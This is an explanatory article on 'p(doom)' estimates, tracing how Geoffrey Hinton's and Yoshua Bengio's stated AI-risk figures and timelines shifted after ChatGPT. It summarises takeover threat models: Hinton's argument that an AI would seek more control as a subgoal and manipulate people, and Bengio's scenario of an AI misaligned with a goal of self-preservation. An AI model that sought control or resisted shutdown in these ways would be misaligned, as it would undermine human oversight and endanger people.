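# How prominent figures' stated estimates of AI risk have changed since ChatGPT

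## What a stated risk estimate says and how it can change

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's guess at the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The notation comes from probability theory, but nobody calculates the number from data, and speakers differ in which outcome and period they mean. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning that hosted many early arguments about dangerous AI. Tyler was sceptical of predictions of doom in general, not only those about AI. He wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suspected that some of them liked the attention. For years, few people outside that community and the AI researchers around it used the term. It spread in 2023,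 after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn publicly of the dangers.

The debate over whether AI could cause human extinction reached a much wider audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic (the company that makes the AI model Claude), accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a laboratory can use a figure like that to express enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The public interpreted it as they would the odds of a plane crash.

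### The people

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Eliezer Yudkowsky are safety advocates. Hinton is a computer scientist who did much of the early work on neural networks. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Bengio founded the Mila research institute in Montreal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and has written for more than two decades about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

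Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Elon Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, helped found OpenAI in 2015 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Their position as company heads, rather than their opinion, puts them in a separate camp, since both have said that AI could destroy humanity and both build it. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and has since founded a company called AMI Labs, is the best-known sceptic. The sceptics think the danger is remote or the whole argument is confused.

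### The advances they refer to

- **November 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in fluent prose.
- **March 2023.** OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly stronger model that did well in professional examinations.
- **Late 2024.** Reasoning models appeared, beginning with OpenAI's o1. They work through a problem at length before answering, which made them much better at mathematics and programming.
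- **2025 and 2026.** Companies turned these models into autonomous agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by running code and operating other software.
- **Late 2026.** The strongest models carry out long software projects with little supervision and have solved famous open problems in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem among them. Axios reported large leaps within a single year in autonomy, in hacking ability and in how far AI speeds up AI research itself.

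### Why two people who both say "10%" may disagree

Suppose Anna and Ben each tell an interviewer that their p(doom) is 10%, but mean different outcomes. Anna means that every human dies, while Ben means loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Ben expects most people to survive that, and might put extinction at 1%, a tenth of Anna's estimate. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted, both usages are common: some speakers mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

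One person's estimates can also differ widely depending on the outcome. In 2023 the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period. A reporter could honestly call either figure Christiano's "p(doom)". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reproduce both in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

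Formal definitions of existential catastrophe can be narrow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* defines it as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left a billion people alive in a rich economy would not count.

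Anna and Ben may also differ about the horizon, the period an estimate covers. Anna may mean 10% within the next ten years, and Ben 10% within the next seventy. If Anna thinks every later decade will be as dangerous as this one, her figure for Ben's period is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists things people mean by the term, with periods ranging from five or ten years to as many as two hundred. King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us.

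The Forecasting Research Institute's study gives some idea of how much an estimate depends on the outcome and period together. In spring 2023 the institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half not, for eight weeks of reading and argument. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, more than a hundred times the sceptics' 0.12%. The estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%, for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being. Because the researchers changed both the outcome and the period, the effect of each can't be separated. The sceptics also expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, but their median date was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

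Then there is the condition. Many estimates assume that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and others leave room for the chance that nobody does. If catastrophe requires AGI, the two are related by

p(doom) = p(AGI) × p(doom given AGI).

Suppose Anna thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 50% chance of wiping out humanity if it does, so her risk estimate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Ben is certain that AGI is coming and thinks it has a 10% chance of going badly, so his estimate is also 10%. If both then learn that AGI is a year away, Anna's estimate rises to 50% and Ben's stays at 10%, though neither has changed their mind about how dangerous AGI is. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, also titled *Stop talking about p(doom)*, proposed quoting the two factors separately for this sort of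 reason, but few people do.

A risk estimate also depends on what the person giving it expects society to do. Yudkowsky and Soares object to single figures because two people may both have a high p(doom) when one thinks the world cannot prevent catastrophe and the other thinks it can but won't. They worry that listeners will mistake the second view for the first and give up. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* pointed out a similar confusion, in which people can take "p(doom)" to mean either the chance that disaster happens or the chance that it is already inevitable.

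Finally, Anna and Ben may differ in how far they defer to other people. Anna's own reasoning leads her to 40%, but most colleagues she respects say 2%, so she settles on 10%. Ben reached 10% alone, without ever asking anybody. Anna's 40% is her independent impression, which is what she concludes before allowing for the views of others. Her 10% is an all-things-considered estimate, which takes into account the views of people who disagree. Ben's 10% is an independent impression. According to *Independent impression*, an encyclopedia entry for the effective altruism community, Yudkowsky, one of the six, suggested the term in 2008 after the blogger Hal Finney asked readers what to call the beliefs we would hold if other people's disagreement did not sway us.

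The distinction matters when averaging people's estimates. If Anna has already moved towards her colleagues' view and a journalist averages her 10% with their 2%, the journalist counts the colleagues' opinion twice. The distinction also explains how one person can sincerely hold two estimates at once. Hinton has given 10 to 20% all things considered and more than 50% on his own reasoning, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists only 50% for him.

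### What can change

A stated view can change in its probability, its horizon or its emphasis. The probability changes when the speaker gives a new number for the same outcome over the same period. The horizon changes when the speaker expects AGI, or the catastrophe, earlier or later than before. The emphasis changes when the speaker chooses to talk about different dangers. For example, someone who used to warn about machines escaping human control may turn to terrorists designing viruses with AI's help, or to unemployment, without having changed any estimate.

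Any of these can change while the others stay the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, shows this across a whole field. Between the 2022 survey and the 2023 one, conducted before and after ChatGPT's release, researchers came to expect human-level AI 13 to 48 years sooner, depending on the wording of the question. Their median probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" stayed at 5% on one wording and 10% on another. However, the 2022 samples for those questions were small (149 and 162 people), and on a separate question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%.

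A person's estimate can therefore change even if the percentage stays the same. Ten percent within thirty years, spread evenly, is about 3.5% per decade, so a person who later says "10% within ten years" has nearly tripled the near-term risk. The period can also shift later. Someone who says "within thirty years" in 2023 and again in 2026 has moved the end of the period from 2053 to 2056.

A revised probability does not always reflect news about the technology. Six of the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute study lowered their estimates while it ran, even though AI had become more capable. Three of the six attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4. Some changes are only noise. Christiano has warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything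 new.

### Why the record is hard to read

Most of the well-known estimates are answers to questions asked in passing. At a conference in early 2024, for example, Musk said that he probably agreed with Hinton "that it's about 10% or 20% or something like that". Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Remarks like these show roughly how worried a person is, but they are too imprecise to distinguish 15% from 20%.

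Reporters tend to simplify these remarks, often in ways that make the risk sound higher. Axios wrote in 2026 that Musk had put the risk "as high as 20%", which was the top of his range. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, from 2024, gave his estimate of 10 or 20% under a headline telling readers not to worry because Musk "disagrees", though he was disagreeing with a 99.999999% chance of doom. The same article listed Hinton's 10% over twenty years beside Bengio's 20%, which had no time period, and LeCun's "<0.01%", which it described as less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Reports can also change the outcome being estimated. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* was about the Grace survey, whose question covered severe disempowerment as well as death.

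Even in careful surveys, estimates of AI risk change with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues showed each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median was 5% for catastrophe from "future AI advances" and 10% for catastrophe from human inability to control future AI systems. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to catastrophe, so the narrower question should have had the lower median. The third version added "within the next 100 years" to the broad question, and its median was also 5%. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of low-probability events.

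A risk estimate depends on who answers as much as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers put an adapted version of the Grace question to the audience at a public event at Harvard University, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. That is about ten times the researchers' 5%, but the audience had chosen to attend, picked from preset bands and answered more than two years later, so the gap doesn't show that fear rose tenfold. Following one person over time avoids the change of respondent but not the changes in wording.

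Headlines can also make an estimate seem to have changed more than the speaker said it had. In December 2024 a BBC radio presenter asked Hinton, who had earlier given a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years, whether his estimate had changed. "Not really, 10 to 20," he answered. When the presenter remarked that this was higher, Hinton said "If anything", partly conceding the point. *'Godfather of AI' Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* (2024), a repost of one of the reports, includes that reply. Newspapers reported the exchange as a change of mind, including the Irish Examiner in *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*.

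## Geoffrey Hinton: a steady number and a shrinking horizon

For most of his career, Geoffrey Hinton thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had expected them in 30 to 50 years, or even later. He had also thought the neural networks he had worked on for four decades were much weaker than the brain, which he considered the better learner. By the time of that interview, he had dropped both beliefs.

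The interview coincided with his departure from Google, where he had been a vice president. Hinton, then 75, said he was leaving partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Two days after the interview, he explained this change of mind at EmTech Digital, a conference held by MIT Technology Review. Brown reported his remarks in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

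### Why he changed his mind

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights hold what the network has learned. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Hinton's early research contributed much to back-propagation, the method that calculates these adjustments.

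A company can put identical copies of one network on a thousand computers and give each copy a different thousandth of a huge library to read. Each computer calculates how the network's weights should change based on what its copy read. The computers then average these changes and apply the result to every copy. Every copy has now learned from the whole library, though each has read only a thousandth of it. The copies are also still identical, so the process can repeat. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said.

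Two digital computers running the same weights do exactly the same thing, so an adjustment that improves one copy improves them all. Brains can't share knowledge this way because no two have the same wiring. The strength of one connection in a physicist's brain would be useless to a student, who has no matching connection to adjust. The physicist has to put the knowledge into sentences and the student has to rebuild it from them, which Hinton called "a long, painful process". A hundred-character sentence takes up 800 bits as plain text, while adjustments to a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, take up 16 trillion bits, or 20 billion times as much.

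Hinton was also struck by how much the models knew for their size. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the biggest chatbots had one trillion, according to Hogg's (2023) report on Hinton's interview with the television programme 60 Minutes. Yet Hinton told the EmTech audience that the models knew a thousand times as much as a person. By these figures, a chatbot holds 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. Knowledge has no standard unit, so the multiple is only illustrative, but the disparity led Hinton to suspect that back-propagation is a better way of learning than whatever the brain does.

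At EmTech he named GPT-4, which he said was starting to do commonsense reasoning. In other interviews he has mentioned PaLM, an earlier Google model that could explain why a joke was funny.

Engineers combine adjustments from many machines when they train a large model, so the point about sharing is hardly in dispute. It applies less to everyday use, because a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while it talks to customers, and one copy learns nothing from another's conversations until the company trains the model again.

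The comparison of connections is weaker evidence. Someone who lives to eighty has about 2.5 billion seconds to fill 100 trillion connections, or about 40,000 connections per second. A language model has far fewer connections and is trained on trillions of words. Brains may be good at learning a lot from a little experience, and networks at compressing a lot of text into a small space, in which case neither is simply the better learner.

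None of this implies that a smarter machine would do harm. Hinton's argument for that was about subgoals, the intermediate aims that help achieve a larger one. He said a system that can set its own subgoals will quickly find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with almost any task. He didn't think a machine's lack of hands would keep people safe, because a machine that had learned manipulation from Machiavelli and every novel ever written could get people to act for it.

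### From "not inconceivable" to 10 to 20%

In the spring of 2023, Hinton mostly described AI risk in words rather than numbers. He said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. At EmTech, he said it was "quite conceivable that humanity is just a passing phase" in the evolution of intelligence. He told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, which he also called a huge risk (Fortune, 2023).

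The first estimate usually attributed to Hinton is 10%, also from 2023. Reports differ on whether it covers twenty years or thirty.

His most informative answer came in June 2024, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a question-and-answer session with him. He thought the existential risk was "more than 50 percent", as quoted in If Anyone Builds It. He said he didn't usually give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he thought a plausible figure was "sort of 10 to 20%".

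Odds show the gap between Hinton's independent impression and his all-things-considered estimate more clearly than percentages do. A 50% chance of catastrophe is even odds, while 20% is one to four and 10% is one to nine. By deferring to his colleagues, Hinton cut his estimate of the odds by a factor of at least four, and perhaps nine or more.

An estimate of this kind can stay the same while the person giving it becomes more frightened. Hinton's public estimate might barely change if new models alarmed him but not most of his colleagues. It also relies on him knowing roughly what the others think. Earlier in the same video, he put Eliezer Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster at 99.999%, but Yudkowsky and his co-author object on their website that this would be "an insane degree of confidence".

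On BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, Hinton gave the same figure he had given METR's audience six months earlier ("Not really, 10 to 20"), though newspapers reported it as a rise. *‘Godfather of AI’ Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* quotes his general reason for worry, that "we've never had to deal with things more intelligent than ourselves before". He didn't mention any new model or experiment. ZME Science highlighted his comparison of people living alongside such machines to three-year-olds.

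He kept to the same range in 2025, though not always for the same outcome. In April he told CBS there was "sort of" a 10% to 20% chance that AI would take over, and called that a wild guess. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* that AI had developed faster than he expected, partly because of agents, and that he now thought AGI might arrive in ten years or less. He compared present-day AI to a tiger cub, which is cute but which nobody should keep unless they are sure it won't kill them when it grows up. In July he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years at 20%, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), and described such numbers as gut feelings.

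Hinton gave the same estimate, 10 to 20%, for an AI takeover and for human extinction. A takeover need not kill everybody, so someone working from a careful model would normally consider it more likely than extinction. Hinton seems to be using the number to express a general level of worry, whichever disaster the interviewer asks about.

### Maternal instincts

In 2025, Hinton's tone changed more than his risk estimate. That August, according to Puresource News, he proposed that engineers give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would care for and protect people.

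The idea grew out of something he had said on Radio 4 the previous December. He could think of hardly any cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The exception was a baby controlling its mother, which had taken a great deal of evolution to bring about. He offered this in 2024 as a reason to worry, but by the following summer he was treating the relationship between mother and baby as a model for designing AI. Most plans for safe AI assume that people will remain in charge, as an employer is in charge of an assistant. Hinton thought this would fail once the assistant was much cleverer than the employer. Zhao (2025), who published a conversation with him that December, described the alternative as a future built "not on dominance, but on care".

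Nobody knows how to build such an instinct. Developers can train a model to behave kindly in the situations they test, but they can't yet show that it would still do so if it were far more capable and in a new situation. Hinton didn't suggest that anyone had solved this. In September 2026 he told the Atlantic that people might be safer with a more intelligent AI if its main concern were human well-being. At present, he said, "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them" (reported in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

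He illustrated the problem with an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent concludes that the best method is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one realizes that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, and didn't mean for it to kill them. In this example, more intelligence makes the machine safer. But a machine could understand what people meant without caring about it, and Hinton's worry about subgoals would still apply to that machine.

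Even if AI had maternal instincts, people might not stay in charge. Hinton said that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it, but he also expected that "a lot of the time it just will take control away from us", because that is how to get things done. A caring AI might therefore greatly reduce the chance of extinction but hardly change the chance of losing control. If Hinton had come to think the proposal would probably work, his estimate for extinction should have fallen below his estimate for loss of control. He continued to give 10 to 20%, so the proposal is better understood as an idea about what might save humanity than as a sign that he expected it to succeed.

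### "Ten years or less"

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Hinton appeared on the BBC's Newsnight. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked him about a claim from inside Anthropic that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within the next ten years. Hinton replied that 10% seemed not unreasonable, though nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate. He added that it would be silly to say the chance was only 1%.

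He was surer that the danger had come closer. He said he had once thought it was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten years or less. Other people expected it much sooner. These remarks come from 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site ifeng based on one in Business Insider.

An unchanged percentage over a shorter period means a higher near-term risk. If the risk is equal in every year, a probability *p* over *n* years corresponds to a yearly risk of

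r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

For 10% over 30 years, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.9^(1/30), or about 0.35%. For 10% over ten years it is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%, three times as much. The same calculation works for each of Hinton's estimates that came with a period:

| Estimate | Outcome as reported | Period | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as newspapers gave it in December 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years | 0.35% |
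| 10%, as TechRadar gave it in April 2024 | "Doom", not defined | 20 years | 0.53% |
| 20%, July 2025 | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 1.11% |
| 10%, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10 years | 1.05% |

By these numbers, the yearly risk had already risen by July 2025, when it was slightly higher than the figure given on Newsnight fourteen months later. Even this comparison is loose, because catastrophic harm includes outcomes less severe than everyone's death.

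Hinton has never said that the risk per year has tripled. The ten-year period on Newsnight came from a claim that Derbyshire put to him, and he only declined to call that claim unreasonable. A constant yearly risk also fits badly with his argument that the danger comes from machines cleverer than people. That argument implies little risk of a takeover before such machines arrive and much more soon afterwards.

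Suppose Hinton thinks superintelligence would bring a 10% chance of extinction whenever it arrived, and that he used to expect it within thirty years and now expects it within ten. He could correctly say 10% both times, because only the expected date would have changed. If the risk were instead a constant 1.05% a year, or 10% per decade, the chance of extinction over the next thirty years would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Which figure applies depends on whether the danger passes once people have survived the first superintelligent machines, and his published remarks don't settle that.

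It is also somewhat unclear what the window referred to. In 2023 Hinton used "30 to 50 years" for the arrival of AI smarter than people, whereas on Newsnight he was answering a question about extinction. He had also shortened the first of these timelines before he gave any probability. In late March 2023, while still at Google, he said on CBS Mornings that he had until quite recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. CBS News' *“Godfather of artificial intelligence” leaves Google* returned to that interview when he resigned. A good part of the shrinkage therefore came before he first gave the 10% figure, so it would be a mistake to compare all of it with an unchanged number.

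The ifeng report notes that Hinton didn't say why his timeline had shortened so much, but remarks he made elsewhere suggest some reasons. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he was already predicting that beings much smarter than people would arrive soon. In an October podcast interview, covered by the Chinese technology site Huxiu in *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), he described discussing a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with OpenAI's GPT. It designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results in minutes, work that used to take about a week. Hinton still had to choose the problem and judge what the result meant. In November he told Channel 4 News that AI was close to recursive self-improvement, where systems develop their own successors without human help. If that happens, progress would no longer depend on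 the speed of human researchers, which is the most direct reason for shortening a timeline.

### Senators and EU leaders

A week after Newsnight, on 16 September 2026, Hinton briefed US senators behind closed doors. He told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. In the October podcast he gave regulators, safety testing and society one or two years to catch up. Both deadlines are for preparation and are much shorter than the ten years or less he gave for the catastrophe.

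His policy proposals had become more definite since 2023. At EmTech that year, Brown reported, he admitted that he had no simple solution to push. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect it, because companies and countries were competing. In 2026 he still didn't expect development to stop, but he wanted companies to prove that a powerful model was safe before releasing it, as drug companies must prove to the US Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe before selling it. Independent evaluators, rather than the companies themselves, would judge the evidence. Companies currently release models first and fix problems afterwards.

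Hinton told the Atlantic that the comparison with medicines was well received in the briefing. He left slightly more optimistic about politicians, according to 虎嗅网, but he pointed out that the senators who attended were already worried about AI and did not represent Congress as a whole. He thought the laboratories' own calls to slow down were better than nothing but not enough. In his view, regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

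On 13 November, Hinton and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, briefed the leaders of the EU's member states in Dublin. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the meeting as the first of its kind. *'Godfather of AI' warns humanity could be 'toast'* (Burne, 2026) reported Hinton's warning at the meeting that humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI.

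His language was darker that month than it had been in 2023. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* (2026), which quotes him in its title, reports his fear that governments may not regulate AI properly until it has caused a major disaster. He also talked about attacks on financial systems and power supplies, and a gap between rich and poor that could tear society apart. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026), Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News asked him whether AI might really exterminate mankind. "I think there is a significant chance of that," he replied, though he said people could still do a lot to prevent it.

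"A significant chance" sounds much worse than "not inconceivable", the phrase Hinton used in the spring of 2023. The change in wording suggests that he had become more willing to alarm people. It doesn't prove that he had privately raised his estimate, because both phrases are compatible with 10%.

### Jensen Huang's objection

On 23 September 2026, between the Senate briefing and the Dublin meeting, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train their models, attacked Hinton's number. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," Huang told Ezra Klein on a New York Times podcast. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Huang also thought such predictions did harm, for example by putting young people off college for fear that AI would take their jobs. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) noted that Hinton had largely conceded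 that the number was unscientific a month earlier, when he said on CNN that estimates like his were a wild guess.

Huang went further and said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. At least one was famously wrong. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, but hospitals still train and employ them ten years later. He has also been wrong in the other direction. By 2023 he thought his earlier forecast that smarter-than-human AI was 30 to 50 years away was much too long, and someone who had relied on it would have been too relaxed about AI.

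In an interview on 13 October, the day he signed an open letter from scientists about containing AI, Hinton told the Guardian that he wasn't making a specific prediction, only warning of a serious danger. If a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he argued, "you wouldn't get on the bus." He added that people had dismissed rogue AI agents as science fiction a few years earlier, "and it's all happened". The Guardian linked this remark to the attack on the software company Hugging Face. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the interview.

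The bus comparison is a reasonable defence of a vague number. A passenger who hears 10% doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 5% or 20%, because all three are far too high for a bus. Huang is right that Hinton didn't derive his estimate from data, but nobody has derived a near-zero figure from data either, and a lack of evidence is a poor reason to assume safety. Hinton presumably meant this when he called 1% silly on Newsnight, although if nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is hard to see how he can rule out 1% so firmly.

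The bus comparison is less useful for deciding what to do. A passenger who waits for the next bus loses very little, whereas giving up AI would mean giving up the medical treatments and scientific discoveries that Hinton expects from it. He wouldn't board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, but he advises governments to let AI development continue and to guide it. These positions are consistent only if he thinks that AI development is already under way and can't be stopped, which is roughly what he has said since 2023 about competition between companies and countries.

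## Yoshua Bengio: from setting the question aside to working on it full time

Yoshua Bengio first spoke publicly about the dangers of AI in March 2023, a few weeks before Geoffrey Hinton left Google. That August, he told TIME that the two had come to very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Both expected AI to outperform people at all tasks within 5 to 20 years. Since then, Hinton has kept repeating a risk estimate of 10 to 20%. Bengio's best-known estimate, about 20%, dates from 2023, and in later interviews he has argued that even a 1% risk would be too much.

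Bengio described his earlier view of AI risk in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a 2023 essay on his website. He had known the arguments for years. One of his students, David Krueger, had worried about loss of control, and in 2019 Bengio read *Human Compatible*, a book on the subject by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He understood Russell's reasoning but didn't think it bore on his own work, because he believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would benefit from AI long before then. He also thought it would be hard to design safety measures for machines that nobody yet knew how to build. He did campaign on nearer problems, such as algorithmic discrimination and autonomous weapons.

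### The winter and spring of 2023

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures. He found questions it answered incoherently and took this as a sign that it was still far from deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. GPT-4 was then noticeably better at reasoning, although he suspected that OpenAI had changed little except the computing power, training time and data.

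This affected him more than it might have affected another researcher, because he had spent over two years on his own method for adding deliberate reasoning to large neural networks. If scale had closed part of the gap to human-level AI, and methods like his might close the rest, it could be near. He cut his forecast to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. In another essay from the same year, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he gave the same range with 95% confidence and said his previous forecast had been 20 to 100 years.

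He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. TIME described his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and reported that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He compared the experience to learning, after a lifetime of trying to do good, that you had been building a bomb.

On 31 May 2023, the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In his essay, he denied saying this. He had told the BBC that the subject was emotionally challenging for people who had built their identity around bringing something useful to the world. He argued that researchers want to think of themselves as good, so they dismiss the danger or look for reassuring arguments. He found this harder when he thought of his 20-month-old grandson.

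In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio put more weight on emotion. He said he had looked away from the risk before 2023 because he wanted to feel good about his work. Reason alone was too weak to overcome that wish, he said, and it took another emotion, his love for his children. The two accounts fit together reasonably well, since he shortened his forecast because of the new models and was moved to act on it by concern for his family.

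Bengio's motive for changing his mind is not evidence that his new view is correct. He admitted in 2023 that biases probably still affected his thinking. In an interview that year, quoted in If Anyone Builds It, he told people who disagreed with him, "Please give me arguments, convince me that we shouldn't worry." By his account, nobody convinced him.

### A formula for the risk

In the FAQ, Bengio suggested that people should estimate the probability of several smaller events instead of guessing p(doom) directly. He defined four statements, each of which assumes that society makes no relevant change to its structure or regulations:

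- **A:** within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford. "Superhuman" means that it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks.
- **B:** if A is true, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something whose success would be catastrophic.
- **C:** if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
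- **D:** if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

PA, PB, PC and PD are the probabilities of these statements. The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The formula multiplies three terms because a catastrophe requires the knowledge to build the machine, at least one dangerous use of it and a failure of defence. The middle term, the chance of at least one dangerous use (B or C), is 1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC), because (1 − PB) × (1 − PC) is the chance that neither happens. Adding PB and PC would double-count the cases where both happen.

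The values in this example are illustrative, not Bengio's own. If PA is 0.8, PB and PC are each 0.3, and PD is 0.5, the chance of no dangerous use is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance of at least one is 0.51. The risk is then 0.8 × 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.204, or about 20%.

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.7 assumes that B and C are independent, which they may not be. If superhuman AI were easy to obtain, for example, both malicious and careless uses would become more likely. If B and C always happened together, the middle term would be 0.3 and the risk 12%. If they never happened together, the middle term would be 0.6 and the risk 24%.

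Bengio recommended polling experts, calculating the risk from each expert's answers, and then averaging those risks. The order of these steps affects the result. Suppose an optimist puts each of the three terms at 0.1 and a pessimist puts each at 0.9. Multiplying the terms gives risks of 0.1% and 72.9%, which average 36.5%. Averaging the terms first gives 0.5 for each, and a risk of only 12.5%.

He also wrote that giving a thousand times fewer people access would reduce the risk by almost as much. If everybody with access is equally likely to cause trouble, independently of the others, the middle term in the example falls from 0.51 to about 0.0007, and the total risk falls from 20% to about 0.03%, roughly a 700-fold reduction. The reduction would be smaller if the few who kept access were more dangerous than everybody else, as a government that wanted to dominate its rivals might be.

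The result is the risk if governments do nothing, so someone who expects strong regulation could accept a high result and still have a low p(doom). The ten-year limit applies only to A, and the formula gives no date for the catastrophe.

Bengio gave his own estimate in a 2023 interview with ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. "I got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic," he said, as quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*. "I got" suggests that he had worked it out, perhaps in a similar way. He didn't define "catastrophic" in that remark, but in the FAQ he used the word for severe damage to human rights and democracy as well as for mass death, so the 20% may cover much more than extinction.

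Bengio doesn't seem to have given a new percentage since. In October 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that major risks could appear in five to ten years, or about 2030 to 2035, and that people should prepare in case they came sooner, as Fortune reported. In 2023 he had expected superhuman AI between 2028 and 2043, so the far end of his range had moved closer, though the two ranges are for different events. When Fortune republished the 2025 interview in 2026, The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* presented it as a renewed warning.

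### Why 1% would be too much

Bengio also told the Wall Street Journal that extinction or the destruction of democracy would be so bad that "even if there was only a 1% chance" of it, the risk would be unacceptable. He used 1% as a hypothetical, to argue that the case for acting doesn't depend on his estimate of 20%.

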